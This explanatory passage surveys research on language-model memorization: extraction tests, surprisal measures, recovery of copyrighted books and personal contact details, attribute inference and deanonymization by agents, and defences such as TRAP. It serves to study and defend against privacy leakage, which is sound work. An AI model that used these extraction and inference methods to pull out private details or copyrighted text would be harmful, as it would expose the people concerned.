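Al Sahili and colleagues' own experiment is more relevant to that question, because it involves text that a model can recite. They gave the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo the first 50 tokens of passages that appeared once in its training data. The model produced 20 candidates for the next 50 tokens, and the researchers tried to pick the true continuation with different tests. Picking the candidate with the highest overall probability was right 50.8 percent of the time. Min-K% Prob was right 51.0 percent of the time, SURP 49.1 percent and Min-K%++ 47.3 percent.

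They then used the same tests to separate the correct continuations from those the model made up. Overall probability had an AUC of 0.83, Min-K% Prob 0.84 and SURP 0.82, but Min-K%++ only 0.56. The formula for Min-K%++ may explain this. A token that the model recites with 99 percent probability can score at most 0.1, because the model had almost no uncertainty about it, while the lucky guess "Felix" scores 1.7. A correction meant to keep predictable text from being mistaken for memorized text can therefore also lower the score of text that is predictable because the model has memorized it.

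## The case that memorized text is predictable text

If a model can recite a passage only by predicting nearly every token in it, including rare names, then searching for memorized material among the target model's surprising tokens may miss it. Most of the evidence for this view comes from extraction experiments.

### What recitation requires

Researchers usually test for extractable memorization by splitting 100 tokens of training text into a prefix, p, and a suffix, s, of 50 tokens each. In the older version of the test, the model continues the prefix by taking its likeliest token at every step, and the passage counts as extracted if the result matches the suffix exactly. Cooper and colleagues use a newer version. They calculate the chance that the model produces the suffix when it picks each token at random according to its probabilities:

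P(s | p) = the probabilities of the 50 suffix tokens multiplied together, each given everything before it

A passage counts as extracted if this chance reaches a threshold. Taking logarithms turns the threshold into a budget of bits:

total surprisal of the suffix ≤ −log₂(threshold)

Their main threshold of 0.1 percent allows about 10 bits for all fifty tokens.

| Probability of each token | Surprisal per token (bits) | Surprisal of 50 tokens (bits) | Chance of reciting all 50 |
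|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.7 | 61 percent |
| 0.95 | 0.074 | 3.7 | 7.7 percent |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 7.6 | 0.5 percent |
| 0.87 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 percent |
| 0.50 | 1 | 50 | 1 in a quadrillion |

A model that gives every correct token in a passage a probability of one half predicts very well by ordinary standards, but it would almost never reproduce the passage word for word.

The budget also limits the surprisal of each token. One token can have 5 bits only if the other 49 average at most about 0.1 bits. If the model reproduces the suffix at least half the time, the whole budget is 1 bit, so every token must have a probability of at least one half. Cooper and colleagues also sampled only from the model's forty most likely tokens at each step, so a passage containing any less likely token cannot be extracted.

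The older test is looser, because a token can be the model's top choice with a probability of only 0.3 (a surprisal of 1.7 bits) if every alternative is less likely. But the two tests select much the same text. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) tested 13,450 passages on GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model. The model reproduced the continuations of 442 exactly, and these passages were also clearly separate from the rest in surprisal.

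No one knows how predictable ordinary prose would be to a perfect model that had never seen it. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial text from a random process with known probabilities. Such a process has an entropy rate, the lowest average surprisal any model can reach on fresh text. Every model's average surprisal on its training text was far below the entropy rate, which only memorization can explain. No model reproduced a 50-token span of fresh text.

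### Whole books

Cooper and colleagues applied their test to 14 models with downloadable parameters and 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training. They started a new 100-token passage every ten characters and measured the share of each book that lay inside at least one extracted suffix. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96 percent.

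Stricter thresholds allow fewer bits for each suffix. The table shows the percentage of a book that meets each threshold. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Minimum chance of reciting the suffix | Bits allowed | *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter*, Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 6.6 | 90.9 | 25.5 | 0.38 |
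| 10 percent | 3.3 | 75.4 | 15.0 | 0.28 |
| 50 percent | 1 | 43.3 | 4.4 | 0.12 |

*Harry Potter* is full of invented names, but in 43 percent of the book, even these names have at most 1 bit of surprisal given the right prefix under Llama 3.1 70B.

The researchers also regenerated the whole novel from the opening text "Mr. and Mrs. D", using a search that keeps the eight most probable continuations at each step. Otherwise, they only inserted the chapter headings, because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter. The result scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

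Such cases are rare. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized less than 2 percent of most of the 200 books, and about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from Books3.

Commercial models can reproduce books too. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They counted only near-verbatim stretches of at least 100 words, and recovered 95.8 percent of the same *Harry Potter* novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so the figures are not a ranking. Most of their experiments on books still in copyright recovered 10 percent or less. The longest near-verbatim stretch, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran to 9,070 words. The researchers had no access to these models' probabilities, so they could not tell how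 confidently the models chose the right words.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and Mireshghallah (2026) found that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of some copyrighted books after further training on other texts. The three models had memorized the same books in the same places, with a correlation of at least 0.90. Cooper and colleagues similarly found that the seven largest models they tested had all memorized the same two regions of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain famous quotations that many websites repeat. Repetition probably explains much of the agreement between models, and it also makes a passage easier to predict.

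### How a recitation begins

If memorized passages are easy to predict once begun, a model should become more certain as it starts reciting one. Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, looked for this pattern in the Pythia models. They gave the models 32 tokens of training text and tracked predictive entropy as the models continued. Entropy fell at about the point where a model began reciting memorized text and rose sharply where it began producing unmemorized text.

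When a passage was only half memorized, the correct tokens came mostly in the first half, in a nearly continuous run. This fits the evidence from membership inference that the signal of memorization extends over neighbouring tokens.

Chen and colleagues also found that the tokens in text their largest model had memorized were slightly more common. The average token in a fully recited continuation appeared about 1.74 billion times in the training data, compared with 1.63 billion for continuations in which the model got every token wrong. The test itself may have produced some of this difference, because text made of common tokens is easier to complete whether or not the model has memorized it.

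In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) observed a sustained rise in Llama 2's predictive entropy before it strayed from an instruction and began to recite training data. A likely explanation for both findings is that many texts could follow at the start, and the model becomes confident once a few tokens have singled out one of them. For example, almost any surname could follow "Mr. and Mrs.", but once a model that has memorized *Harry Potter* has seen the book's whole first line, it can predict the text that follows with little uncertainty.

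Stoehr and colleagues tested which words in a prefix the continuation depends on. They replaced the prefix tokens one at a time with random tokens and counted how many of the 50 continuation tokens stayed the same before the first change. On average, a replacement reduced this count by about 12 for memorized passages and by about 33 for other passages, where the comparison was with what the model had originally written. Memorized passages were therefore harder to disrupt, but replacing one of a few distinctive words could still disrupt them. One passage came from a newsletter sign-up form that asks the reader to "enter a valid email address". Replacing "email", about 20 tokens before the recited part, made the model diverge from the passage 45 tokens earlier and write a different, mostly sensible description of the newsletter.

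The researchers found that one of the model's attention heads, which are components that select which earlier tokens to draw on, focused on rare words. Its attention to a token correlated at −0.97 with how common the token was. They suggest that the model may identify a passage by its collection of rare words and then look up the rest. They studied only one model, which is tiny by current standards.

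A rare word can therefore be the cue for a memorized passage while most of the content lies in the words that follow. Suppose a model has memorized a long story that begins "The vet called the cat Mortimer." The name may distinguish this story from every other story about a vet and a cat. Changing it to "Felix" in the prompt could stop the recitation, but the model's parameters would not change, and another line from the story might still bring back the rest. Luo and colleagues' prompts for email addresses also relied on a cue, since they worked mainly when they included the owner's name.

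The cue can be rare overall and still have low surprisal, meaning that it is easy to predict in context. "Email" is rarer in the training data than "the" or "of", but it is easy to predict after "Please enter a valid". The attention head responds to how rare a word is overall, so a method that selects tokens by surprisal could miss this cue.

The opening words of a passage may matter for a similar reason. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a family of open multilingual models, says that verbatim recall usually depends on the initial tokens. The developers masked the loss on selected tokens, and the models showed no verbatim memorization, even of texts that appeared 128 times in training. The report suggests that the masking prevented the models from linking the opening tokens to a long, continuous passage, but the result doesn't show that the opening tokens were the cause.

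More context can also reveal memorized text that a short prefix misses. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5 percent of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prefixes. The model was the same, so it had memorized most of the text that looked unmemorized with the shorter prefixes. This is a problem for any ranking of tokens by the target model's surprisal, because the same token can look surprising or predictable depending on how much text comes before it.

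### Completing text without memorizing it

A model can also complete a passage it has never seen. For example, it can continue "XI, XII, XIII" with "XIV" using only the rules of Roman numerals. So although recitation requires low surprisal, low surprisal may not be evidence of memorization.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by deleting text and retraining. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. When they gave it the first 25 tokens of every document, it produced the next 25 exactly in 151,598 cases. They deleted every copy of these 50-token sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 percent of them.

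Much of this was probably still memorization of slightly different copies. The researchers searched the training data for a few randomly chosen surviving sequences and found near-duplicates of every one. They then tried a stricter filter, deleting any 50-token stretch that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences. The model retrained on this data completed only about 1 percent. The surviving sequences also changed from text such as famous quotations to simple patterns such as counting.

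Both figures are poor estimates of how often a model completes text without memorizing it. The 40 percent figure is too high because it includes near-copies, and the 1 percent figure may be too low. Five shared tokens can be a common phrase such as "at the end of the", so deleting every stretch that contains them also removes text from which a model could have learned the general pattern.

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the experiment with exact deletion on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model. They removed 1,000 sequences that an earlier model had completed, and the new model still completed 74.4 percent of them, though an appendix puts the figure only at "above 60%". Many of the completed passages were software licences and other boilerplate. Exact deletion of a licence notice dated 2013 would leave the same notice dated 2014 in place,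 which may explain why the share was higher than in the original experiment. They didn't try the stricter filter.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues showed that a model can memorize a text without training on an intact copy. They made up to 2,000 copies of a short text, replaced about half the tokens in each with random ones, and trained models on the damaged copies. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could then complete the original text exactly. Each copy kept different tokens, so together the copies contained the whole text. Someone who searched the training data for exact matches would therefore wrongly conclude that the model had generated the text without memorizing it.

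Researchers often remove boilerplate before they measure memorization. Stoehr and colleagues left out passages containing words such as "license" and "copyright", and *Apertus* excluded highly structured passages with little variety. These filters make the remaining completions better evidence of memorization, but they can't remove every passage that a model could have predicted from general knowledge.

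### Testing for common phrasing

Retraining a model for every passage is expensive. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a cheaper test that needs only the target model. It compares how likely a suffix is after its own prefix with how likely it is after unrelated text:

score = P(s | p) / P(s)

To estimate P(s), they give the model 5,000 prefixes drawn at random from its training data and average the probabilities it assigns to the suffix. The logarithm of the score is a difference in surprisal, this time between two contexts instead of two models:

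log₂(score) = surprisal of the suffix after random text − surprisal after its own prefix

Suppose a model gives each of two suffixes a probability of 1/2 after its own prefix. After random text, it gives the first an average probability of one in a thousand and the second one in a billion. The first scores 500, or about 9 bits, and the second scores 500 million, or about 29 bits. The second suffix depends much more on its prefix, which suggests that the model has memorized that suffix and prefix together. The paper's example of the opposite case is "The murder was committed by John Doe", where the model may give the name a high probability only because it is a common placeholder.

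A passage counts as memorized only if its suffix is likely enough after its own prefix and the suffix's score exceeds a cutoff. Tiwari and colleagues set each model's cutoff at the average score of suffixes known to be easy to predict.

They applied the test to two families of open models, OPT and the original Llama. In the largest models, 55 to 90 percent of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second, so they were consistent with common phrasing. The share was highest for four-token names, many of which belong to well-known people and places. For these names, the first condition required a probability of only 1 percent, which allows 1.7 bits per token, compared with 0.2 in Cooper and colleagues' test. Many short, famous names were likely to meet such a lenient condition without having been memorized from one document.

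Tiwari and colleagues also tested 1,000 longer sequences that each appear only once in the training data. About 40 percent of those the models could complete still failed the second condition, so a passage that appears only once can still consist largely of stock language.

To check the score against counterfactual memorization, Tiwari and colleagues chose 50 Wikipedia passages that ended in names. They trained a small model on all the articles, then trained another model for each passage with that passage removed. The two measures correlated at 0.71, so the score accounts for about half of the variation in the counterfactual results. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and recommend using the score to rank passages, not as an exact substitute for counterfactual memorization.

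Another weakness is that the cutoff is an average, so some of the easy suffixes used to set it may score above it and count as memorized. The test could also count a simple pattern as memorized. "XIV, XV, XVI" is likely after "XI, XII, XIII" and unlikely after random text, so it could score high even though the model is only continuing the sequence.

The opposite error matters more for removing knowledge. One of the low-scoring sequences was "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski", which names a Watergate prosecutor. No rule of English leads from the title to the name, so a model must have learned the connection from its training data. If many documents mention him, the model could have learned the connection without this one, but the fact is still stored in its parameters. A low score therefore shows, at most, that a completion doesn't depend on one passage.

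A model that reproduces a long stretch of distinctive prose is less likely to be just using common phrases. Cooper and colleagues ran their test on Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 reproduced only widely copied quotations from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama.

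They also tested Llama 3.1 70B on a novel published in 2025, after its training data ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the model's chance of reciting any of the roughly 62,000 passages was below one in a quadrillion, or at least 50 bits of surprisal per suffix. An extracted suffix has at most 10. The gap of 40 bits is far too large to come from lucky guessing, but it could come from four rare names that each became 10 bits easier to predict, or from fifty ordinary words that each became 0.8 bits easier. We can't tell which from the extraction test, because it gives only one probability for the whole suffix.

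## Sensitive facts in predictable continuations

A model may easily predict an email address, a criminal conviction or a home city that the person concerned would rather keep private. This can happen in at least three ways.

A model can produce a sensitive fact by following a pattern, without having memorized the fact. Suppose Nora Finch works at Elmbrook Vets, where every email address is the person's first name, a dot and their surname, followed by the practice's domain. A model that sees a colleague's address in the prompt can write Nora's with very low surprisal, even if it has never seen her address.

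A personal fact can become common knowledge when many sources repeat it. If thousands of web pages report a politician's conviction, almost any competent model will predict it after the politician's name.

A model can also infer the fact from other facts. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) give the example of an online comment about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 correctly placed the writer in Melbourne, because drivers there are known for this manoeuvre.

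All three predictions depend on something the model has stored, but only the conviction is sensitive. The other two depend on a naming convention and a fact about traffic in Melbourne.

As with the capital of Germany, comparing two models' surprisals won't reveal the conviction if both know about it. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, compares different people under the same model instead:

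score = (surprisal of the fact after "This person" − surprisal after the real name) − α × (the average of the same difference for similar names)

The last term should stop a model from getting credit for guessing a nationality from a surname, and α sets its weight. By this test, a model has learned a fact if the true answer scores higher than alternatives such as other occupations or birthplaces. Staufer tested 15 models on facts about 200 people and found that the models memorized more about people with a larger web presence. Larger models also memorized more.

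### Completing an email address

Luo and colleagues examined how often patterns explain why a model can recover contact details. They used three multilingual models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, whose training data is public. They collected names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from that data. They then gave each model the 100 tokens before an address or number and took its most likely continuation.

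They then measured how much of the answer the prompt had already revealed, ignoring punctuation and capital letters:

overlap = length of the longest run of characters shared by prompt and answer / length of the answer

For email addresses, they calculate the overlap separately for the parts before and after the @ sign, leaving out endings such as "com", and average the two results, weighted by length. The prompt "The email of Nora Finch is" contains all nine letters of "norafinch", but its longest match with the twelve-letter "elmbrookvets" is one letter. The overlap is (9 + 1) / 21, or about 0.48. If the prompt also names the clinic, the overlap is 1.

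Luo and colleagues count a success as possible evidence of memorization only if the overlap is below a chosen limit. They call this cue-resistant memorization. The table shows the results for the largest model before they applied any limit.

| | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered | 527 (1.08 percent) | 118 (0.23 percent) |
| Average overlap when recovered | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Average overlap when not recovered | 0.50 | 0.18 |

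Among prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell to almost zero in every language. Half of the recovered phone numbers were French, which the researchers attribute to many nearly identical numbers in the French data. The model still succeeded on a few low-overlap prompts, including one where it recovered an English phone number with an overlap of only 0.20.

Prompts built around a person's name but not the original text recovered 0.06 percent of email addresses. About 80 percent of the recovered addresses were at Gmail, and the part before the @ sign usually followed directly from the name.

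The most convincing evidence comes from a test on 16,826 examples with email addresses that were not in the training data. At any given level of overlap, the model recovered these addresses about as often as those it had trained on. If memory had helped much, the model should have recovered the training addresses more often.

Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies greatly overestimated how much personal information models memorize. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about strings that earlier work had reported as memorized by Pythia-1B. The inspected examples were predictable patterns or common internet text, and none contained sensitive personal information.

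But Luo and colleagues based their results on a few hundred successes from older models. They repeated the experiment with GPT-J, an English model from 2021, and again found more overlap in successes than in failures (0.77 versus 0.55). They did not test current commercial models or attacks that use a model's internal workings.

The overlap limit also excludes some real memories. If a model had memorized Nora Finch's address, a prompt containing her name and workplace would still have an overlap of 1, and the success wouldn't count. So the method can show that a success doesn't prove memorization, but it can't show that the model has memorized nothing.

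### Personal details that models do memorize

Better evidence of memorization comes from experiments that control a model's training data. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) generated biographies of fictional people, with details such as a nationality, a birthday, a university and a random identification code. They chose at random which biographies to insert into a model's training data and how often, up to 256 times.

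When the training data included 16 copies of a biography and the prompt contained most of it, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens could supply a missing detail with close to 100 percent accuracy. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the person's name. The rest of the biography can identify Dora Sloan without naming her university, so this cue differs from the overlap in Luo and colleagues' prompts. Because the researchers assigned the number of copies at random, the rise in accuracy with more copies must come from training on the additional copies.

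Models trained on paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies could still answer questions about the person, so they had not merely memorized fixed strings. With many repetitions of each biography, the larger model did better when given only the name if it had trained on paraphrases rather than exact copies.

Wei and colleagues also found that memorization was weaker when the same biographies were part of a training set five times as large. A smaller model that saw them only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end. These results may partly reconcile the two studies, since most private email addresses probably appear only a few times in a web collection.

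Further training on a small, sensitive dataset carries a greater risk. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this with clinical cases, invented job applications, and student essays containing real names and contact details. In one experiment, each applicant had a "portal number" calculated from six details in the application using a rule that did not appear in the text. The models learned an easy rule within a few passes through the data and memorized almost none of the numbers, but when the rule was too hard to learn, they memorized which number belonged to which applicant.

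In another experiment, 20 of 2,000 training examples required the model to give an applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the application. The model memorized these 20 numbers almost perfectly, although its overall performance looked normal. Developers often stop training when a model no longer improves on unseen text. Here the other 1,980 examples kept the model improving for several more passes through the data, and it saw the 20 numbers again in each pass.

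These results support the surprising-token view, provided that surprisal is measured with a reference model. The model memorized what it could not infer from the other examples, and showed little memorization of numbers it could work out. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues argue that the contact details in the essays resemble the favourite numbers, because they are hard to predict but appear in text that is easy to learn.

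### Why easy and memorized tokens can look alike

A fully memorized token and one that was always easy to predict can get the same score under the target model. If the model gives a probability of 0.99 to both the "com" at the end of a familiar email domain and the last digit of a memorized phone number, their surprisals are identical. Correcting for the model's uncertainty, as Min-K%++ does, doesn't distinguish them, because both tokens still score about 0.1.

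| | "com" | Memorized digit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the target model | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Surprisal under the target model (bits) | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Score corrected for uncertainty | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability under a reference model | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Surprisal drop (bits) | 0 | 3.3 |

Only the reference model separates general patterns from memorized details. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues randomly split their data in half and train a model identically on each half. Each model then serves as the reference for the other. Patterns found in both halves cancel out, while details found in only one produce a surprisal drop in the model trained on that half. Averaged over many random splits and training runs, the drop equals counterfactual memorization measured in log-probabilities, although the result from a single pair of models is noisy.

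Their method, TRAP, uses the surprisal drop during training to discourage memorization:

loss on each token = surprisal + w × max(0, surprisal drop − ε)

The threshold ε is usually zero, and w sets the strength of the penalty. With w = 1, once a token's drop exceeds the threshold, training stops rewarding the model for predicting that token better. No one has to label the sensitive tokens first. On the essays and clinical cases, TRAP reduced memorization to near the level of an untrained model with little loss in performance. The researchers did not test it against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

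The comparison would still miss the politician's conviction if both halves of the data mentioned it. The researchers avoided this by keeping each person's sensitive details in only one half.

### Inferring facts that the text doesn't state

A language model can correctly infer facts about someone who is absent from its training data. Staab and colleagues gave nine models comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to infer attributes such as age, income, location and relationship status. The models' first guesses were up to 85 percent accurate. The researchers checked whether the models had memorized the comments and found only a few common quotations and web addresses. Tools that remove personal information from text did not prevent the inferences, partly because they left in clues such as regional slang.

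The correct answers came from researchers who read the profiles and sometimes searched the web, not from the people who wrote them, so the score measures how often the models agreed with careful human readers. Those readers needed about 112 hours, and the researchers estimate that the models cost a hundredth as much and worked 240 times as fast.

A model can also infer a fact that its developers have withheld from its training data. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, further trained GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between Paris, labelled "City 50337", and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No training document identified City 50337, but the model could often answer questions about its name, its country and the food people eat there. It did worse when the researchers included up to 200 of the clues in the prompt instead of training on them, which suggests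 that it combined the clues during training.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, but the ability was unreliable, especially when smaller models dealt with complex facts. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports a related experiment in which GPT-4o learned descriptions of fictional chatbots and then used them to work out which chatbot had written sample text. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability.

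Memorization and inference can also work together. Wei and colleagues added conversations with random usernames to their training data, each written to suit a persona. The models did close to chance at picking the right persona for a username. But after training on 64 copies of each conversation, the best model picked the right username for a persona from ten options 34 percent of the time. It had memorized the conversations, but it also needed some inference to link the usernames to the personas.

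More recent systems can search for further clues, so they may need to store very little about a person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes agents that read an anonymized online profile, search the web and work out who wrote it. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested agents on film ratings that Netflix released without names. With the fewest clues, the agents recovered 79.2 percent of identities, compared with 56.0 percent for an older matching method.

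### Storage and harm

Many of these cases are not memorization, so they don't show where memorized knowledge lies. Hartmann and colleagues point out that a model may recover a missing attribute just by knowing which attributes usually go together. Under their counterfactual test, the model had probably memorized the attribute if another model, trained without the person's record, can't recover it. By this standard, the hook-turn example is not memorization of anyone's location.

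The politician's conviction, by contrast, is stored in the model's parameters, like the name of the Watergate prosecutor, even if it doesn't depend on any one article. An objection that applies to inferred facts therefore doesn't apply to widely repeated ones.

The distinction also matters less to the person whose information the model reveals. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes a query in which ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Websites often ask for a pet's name as a security question, so the name could help someone break into an account. Even if the cat's name is as surprising as "Mortimer", the tool could find it without having memorized it.

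European regulators disagree about how much it matters whether a model stores personal data. According to Staufer, the data protection authorities in Hamburg and Denmark have argued that models learn statistical relationships between tokens and do not store personal data. The European Data Protection Board says that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that developers must assess whether someone could extract the data by means reasonably likely to be used. The Board's approach depends more on what a model can reveal than on how it represents the information.

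How a model produces a fact can still affect how much harm it does. A guess at Nora Finch's email address adds little for someone who already knows her name and the clinic's naming convention, and it doesn't confirm that the address exists. Inferring a stranger's city from hundreds of comments could save a stalker hours of work. A wrong inference can also do harm if people believe it.

Whether a model memorized a sensitive fact or inferred it also affects what developers can do about it. They can try to remove a memorized phone number by acting on its digits. To stop a model from placing the commuter in Melbourne, they might have to remove a harmless fact about the city's traffic, and other clues could still give the location away. For "City 50337", no token in the training data states the answer. Developers could face the same obstacle when they try to withhold hazardous technical knowledge.

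## Comparing models that did and did not see the text

When a text states a fact, researchers can compare a model trained on the text with one that wasn't to see which tokens became easier to predict. Much of the dispute over surprising tokens depends on which of these two models is used to measure surprise.

### Four cases

A token's surprisal can be high or low under the reference model, and high or low under the target model.

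| Reference model | Target model | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Learned from exposure | "Mortimer", after hundreds of repetitions |
| High | High | Never learned | A phone number that appeared once and left no trace |
| Low | Low | Already predictable | "Berlin" after "The capital of Germany is" |
| Low | High | Forgotten, or made less likely | "color", after further training on British text |

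"Mortimer" and "Berlin" both now have low surprisal under the target model, while "Mortimer" and the forgotten phone number both had high surprisal under the reference model, so neither model's surprisal is enough to single out "Mortimer". The tokens with the highest surprisal under the target model will mainly be ones it hasn't learned. The ranking that Hu and colleagues use can avoid this problem only if the target model has memorized almost all of the passage.

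Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, measured how common the four cases are when a model is trained on a new subject. They further trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and tracked its surprisal on about 320,000 tokens that it had not trained on. Surprisal fell from high to low on 26 percent of these tokens, stayed low on 51 percent, stayed high on 11 percent and rose from low to high on 12 percent.

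The 26 percent can't be memorization of the test pages, so it must come from learning about mathematics or how people write about it. The percentages count tokens, not bits. Many tokens' surprisal also fluctuated throughout training, so comparing two snapshots may put some of them in the wrong group.

### What the reference model already knows

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that what counts as memorization depends on the choice of reference. The crudest of the three kinds they describe gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, each would have a surprisal of 16 bits, and the drop would be 16 minus the target model's surprisal. In the clinic directory, the stock words "or call us on" would then look just as memorized as the digits. The largest drops would fall on the tokens to which the target model gives the highest probability, the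 reverse of the ranking by Hu and colleagues.

A general language model is a better reference because it has learned ordinary English. But it may not have learned how directories are usually worded, so comparing against it would count knowledge of that wording as memorization too. The third kind of reference, used in the paper's own method, is trained on the other half of the data, which contains plenty of directory entries but not these ones.

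With this kind of reference, the expected drop per token equals the generalization gap, which is the difference between a model's surprisal on unseen text and on its own training text. This holds because the reference model has not seen the target model's training text. Developers track the generalization gap to decide when to stop training.

However, reference models take a lot of compute to train. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025), which describes a way to assess privacy risk token by token, notes that membership tests designed for large language models tend to avoid them for this reason.

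### Training with and without a document

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced counterfactual memorization, define it as a difference between two averages:

counterfactual memorization of x = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

Accuracy here is the share of tokens for which the model's top guess is correct given the true preceding text, so a token counts only if training changes the top guess. "Mortimer" would count in full, but a word whose probability rose from 0.6 to 0.99, which was already the top guess, would not count even though its surprisal fell by 0.7 bits. The measure can therefore miss many of the small gains on ordinary words that the predictable-text view depends on.

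The researchers used three collections of text: news articles, general web pages and Wikipedia. For each collection, they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, so each document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of about 300. Chance differences between training runs would obscure the effect of one document if only two models were compared, although that would take far less compute. Rankings from separate groups of models agreed closely once each group contained about 96 models.

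Unconventional text scored highest. A news report written entirely in capital letters scored 0.65, which means training on it raised accuracy by 65 percentage points. A recipe scored 0.58, a story about a suspended student 0.28, and an article from a stock-options template 0.04.

Scores peaked for documents of intermediate difficulty. The easiest documents scored low because models could predict them without having seen them. The hardest also scored low, because even the models trained on them couldn't learn them. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, since the researchers measured difficulty by adding the two accuracies. If both are close to 0, or both close to 1, they can't be far apart. The result also doesn't show which tokens the models memorized, because a document of intermediate difficulty can contain both unguessable names and obvious phrases.

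Duplicated text also scored low. About 38,000 of the news articles had at least one near-duplicate, and among these, the correlation between the number of near-duplicates and the score was −0.39. In extraction studies, by contrast, models memorize repeated text more. The results differ because the score compares models that trained on an article with models that did not, and the second group may still have trained on near-copies. If an article has nine near-copies and each model trains on a random quarter of the collection, only about 8 percent of the models without the article will also lack all nine copies. The rest can learn most of its wording from a copy.

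These small models had about 112 million parameters and went through their training data 60 times. Their accuracy on unseen text started to decline after about five passes. By the end, the news models predicted 47.6 percent of tokens correctly in their training articles and 31.1 percent in unseen ones. Large models often go through most of their data only once, so they probably memorize much less of a typical document.

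Repeating the experiment on a large model would be very expensive. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* notes that counterfactual memorization and the related measure of contextual memorization require access to the training data and retraining without the text, while a recitation test needs only the finished model.

### How the drop is distributed within a text

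In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) calculated the surprisal drop at each of 1.72 million tokens in 11,833 sequences, using twelve combinations of model and dataset. They excluded the tokens that had become less likely and added up the drops on the rest.

Across cases, the tenth of tokens with the largest drops accounted for 30 to 89 percent of the total. But 47 to 94 percent of all tokens had some drop.

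The invented page of prose with 400 ordinary words and ten rare names would be slightly less concentrated than any of the measured texts. The top tenth of its words would be the ten names and 31 of the ordinary words, which together hold 131 of the 500 bits saved, or 26 percent. The measured texts therefore support the surprising-token view more than that example does, some of them much more.

The researchers ranked tokens by their drop in surprisal rather than by surprisal itself. But a token's drop can't exceed its surprisal under the reference model, so any token that became 8 bits easier to predict must have started with at least 8 bits of surprisal. When a few very large drops make up most of the total, most of the memorized bits must therefore be in tokens with high surprisal under the reference model.

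The share of tokens with any drop is weaker evidence for the other view. Two equally good models with the same exposure to a text would still differ slightly at most tokens, and each would predict about half of them better than the other. A share of 47 percent could therefore be mostly noise, but 94 percent could not.

Tokens with a drop also tended to occur in short, unbroken runs. For the model Qwen3 on a set of school mathematics problems, these runs averaged 1.64 tokens, and 61 percent were a single token. If half the tokens had a drop and were scattered at random, the average run would be two tokens long. A model can still recite fifty tokens in a row even if training made only half of them easier.

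### Does the drop reflect exposure?

A drop in surprisal could come from general learning rather than from the particular text. To test this, Zhang, Shang and Li compared models trained with and without a given sequence and measured how much each token gained from its inclusion. They then checked whether the surprisal drop predicted which tokens gained most.

The researchers measured success by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for membership tests. Here it is the chance that a token from the group that gained most scores higher than one from the rest. The drop between two models with 2.8 billion parameters predicted the gains in a separate model with 6.9 billion with an AUROC of 0.95. The target model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.48, no better than guessing.

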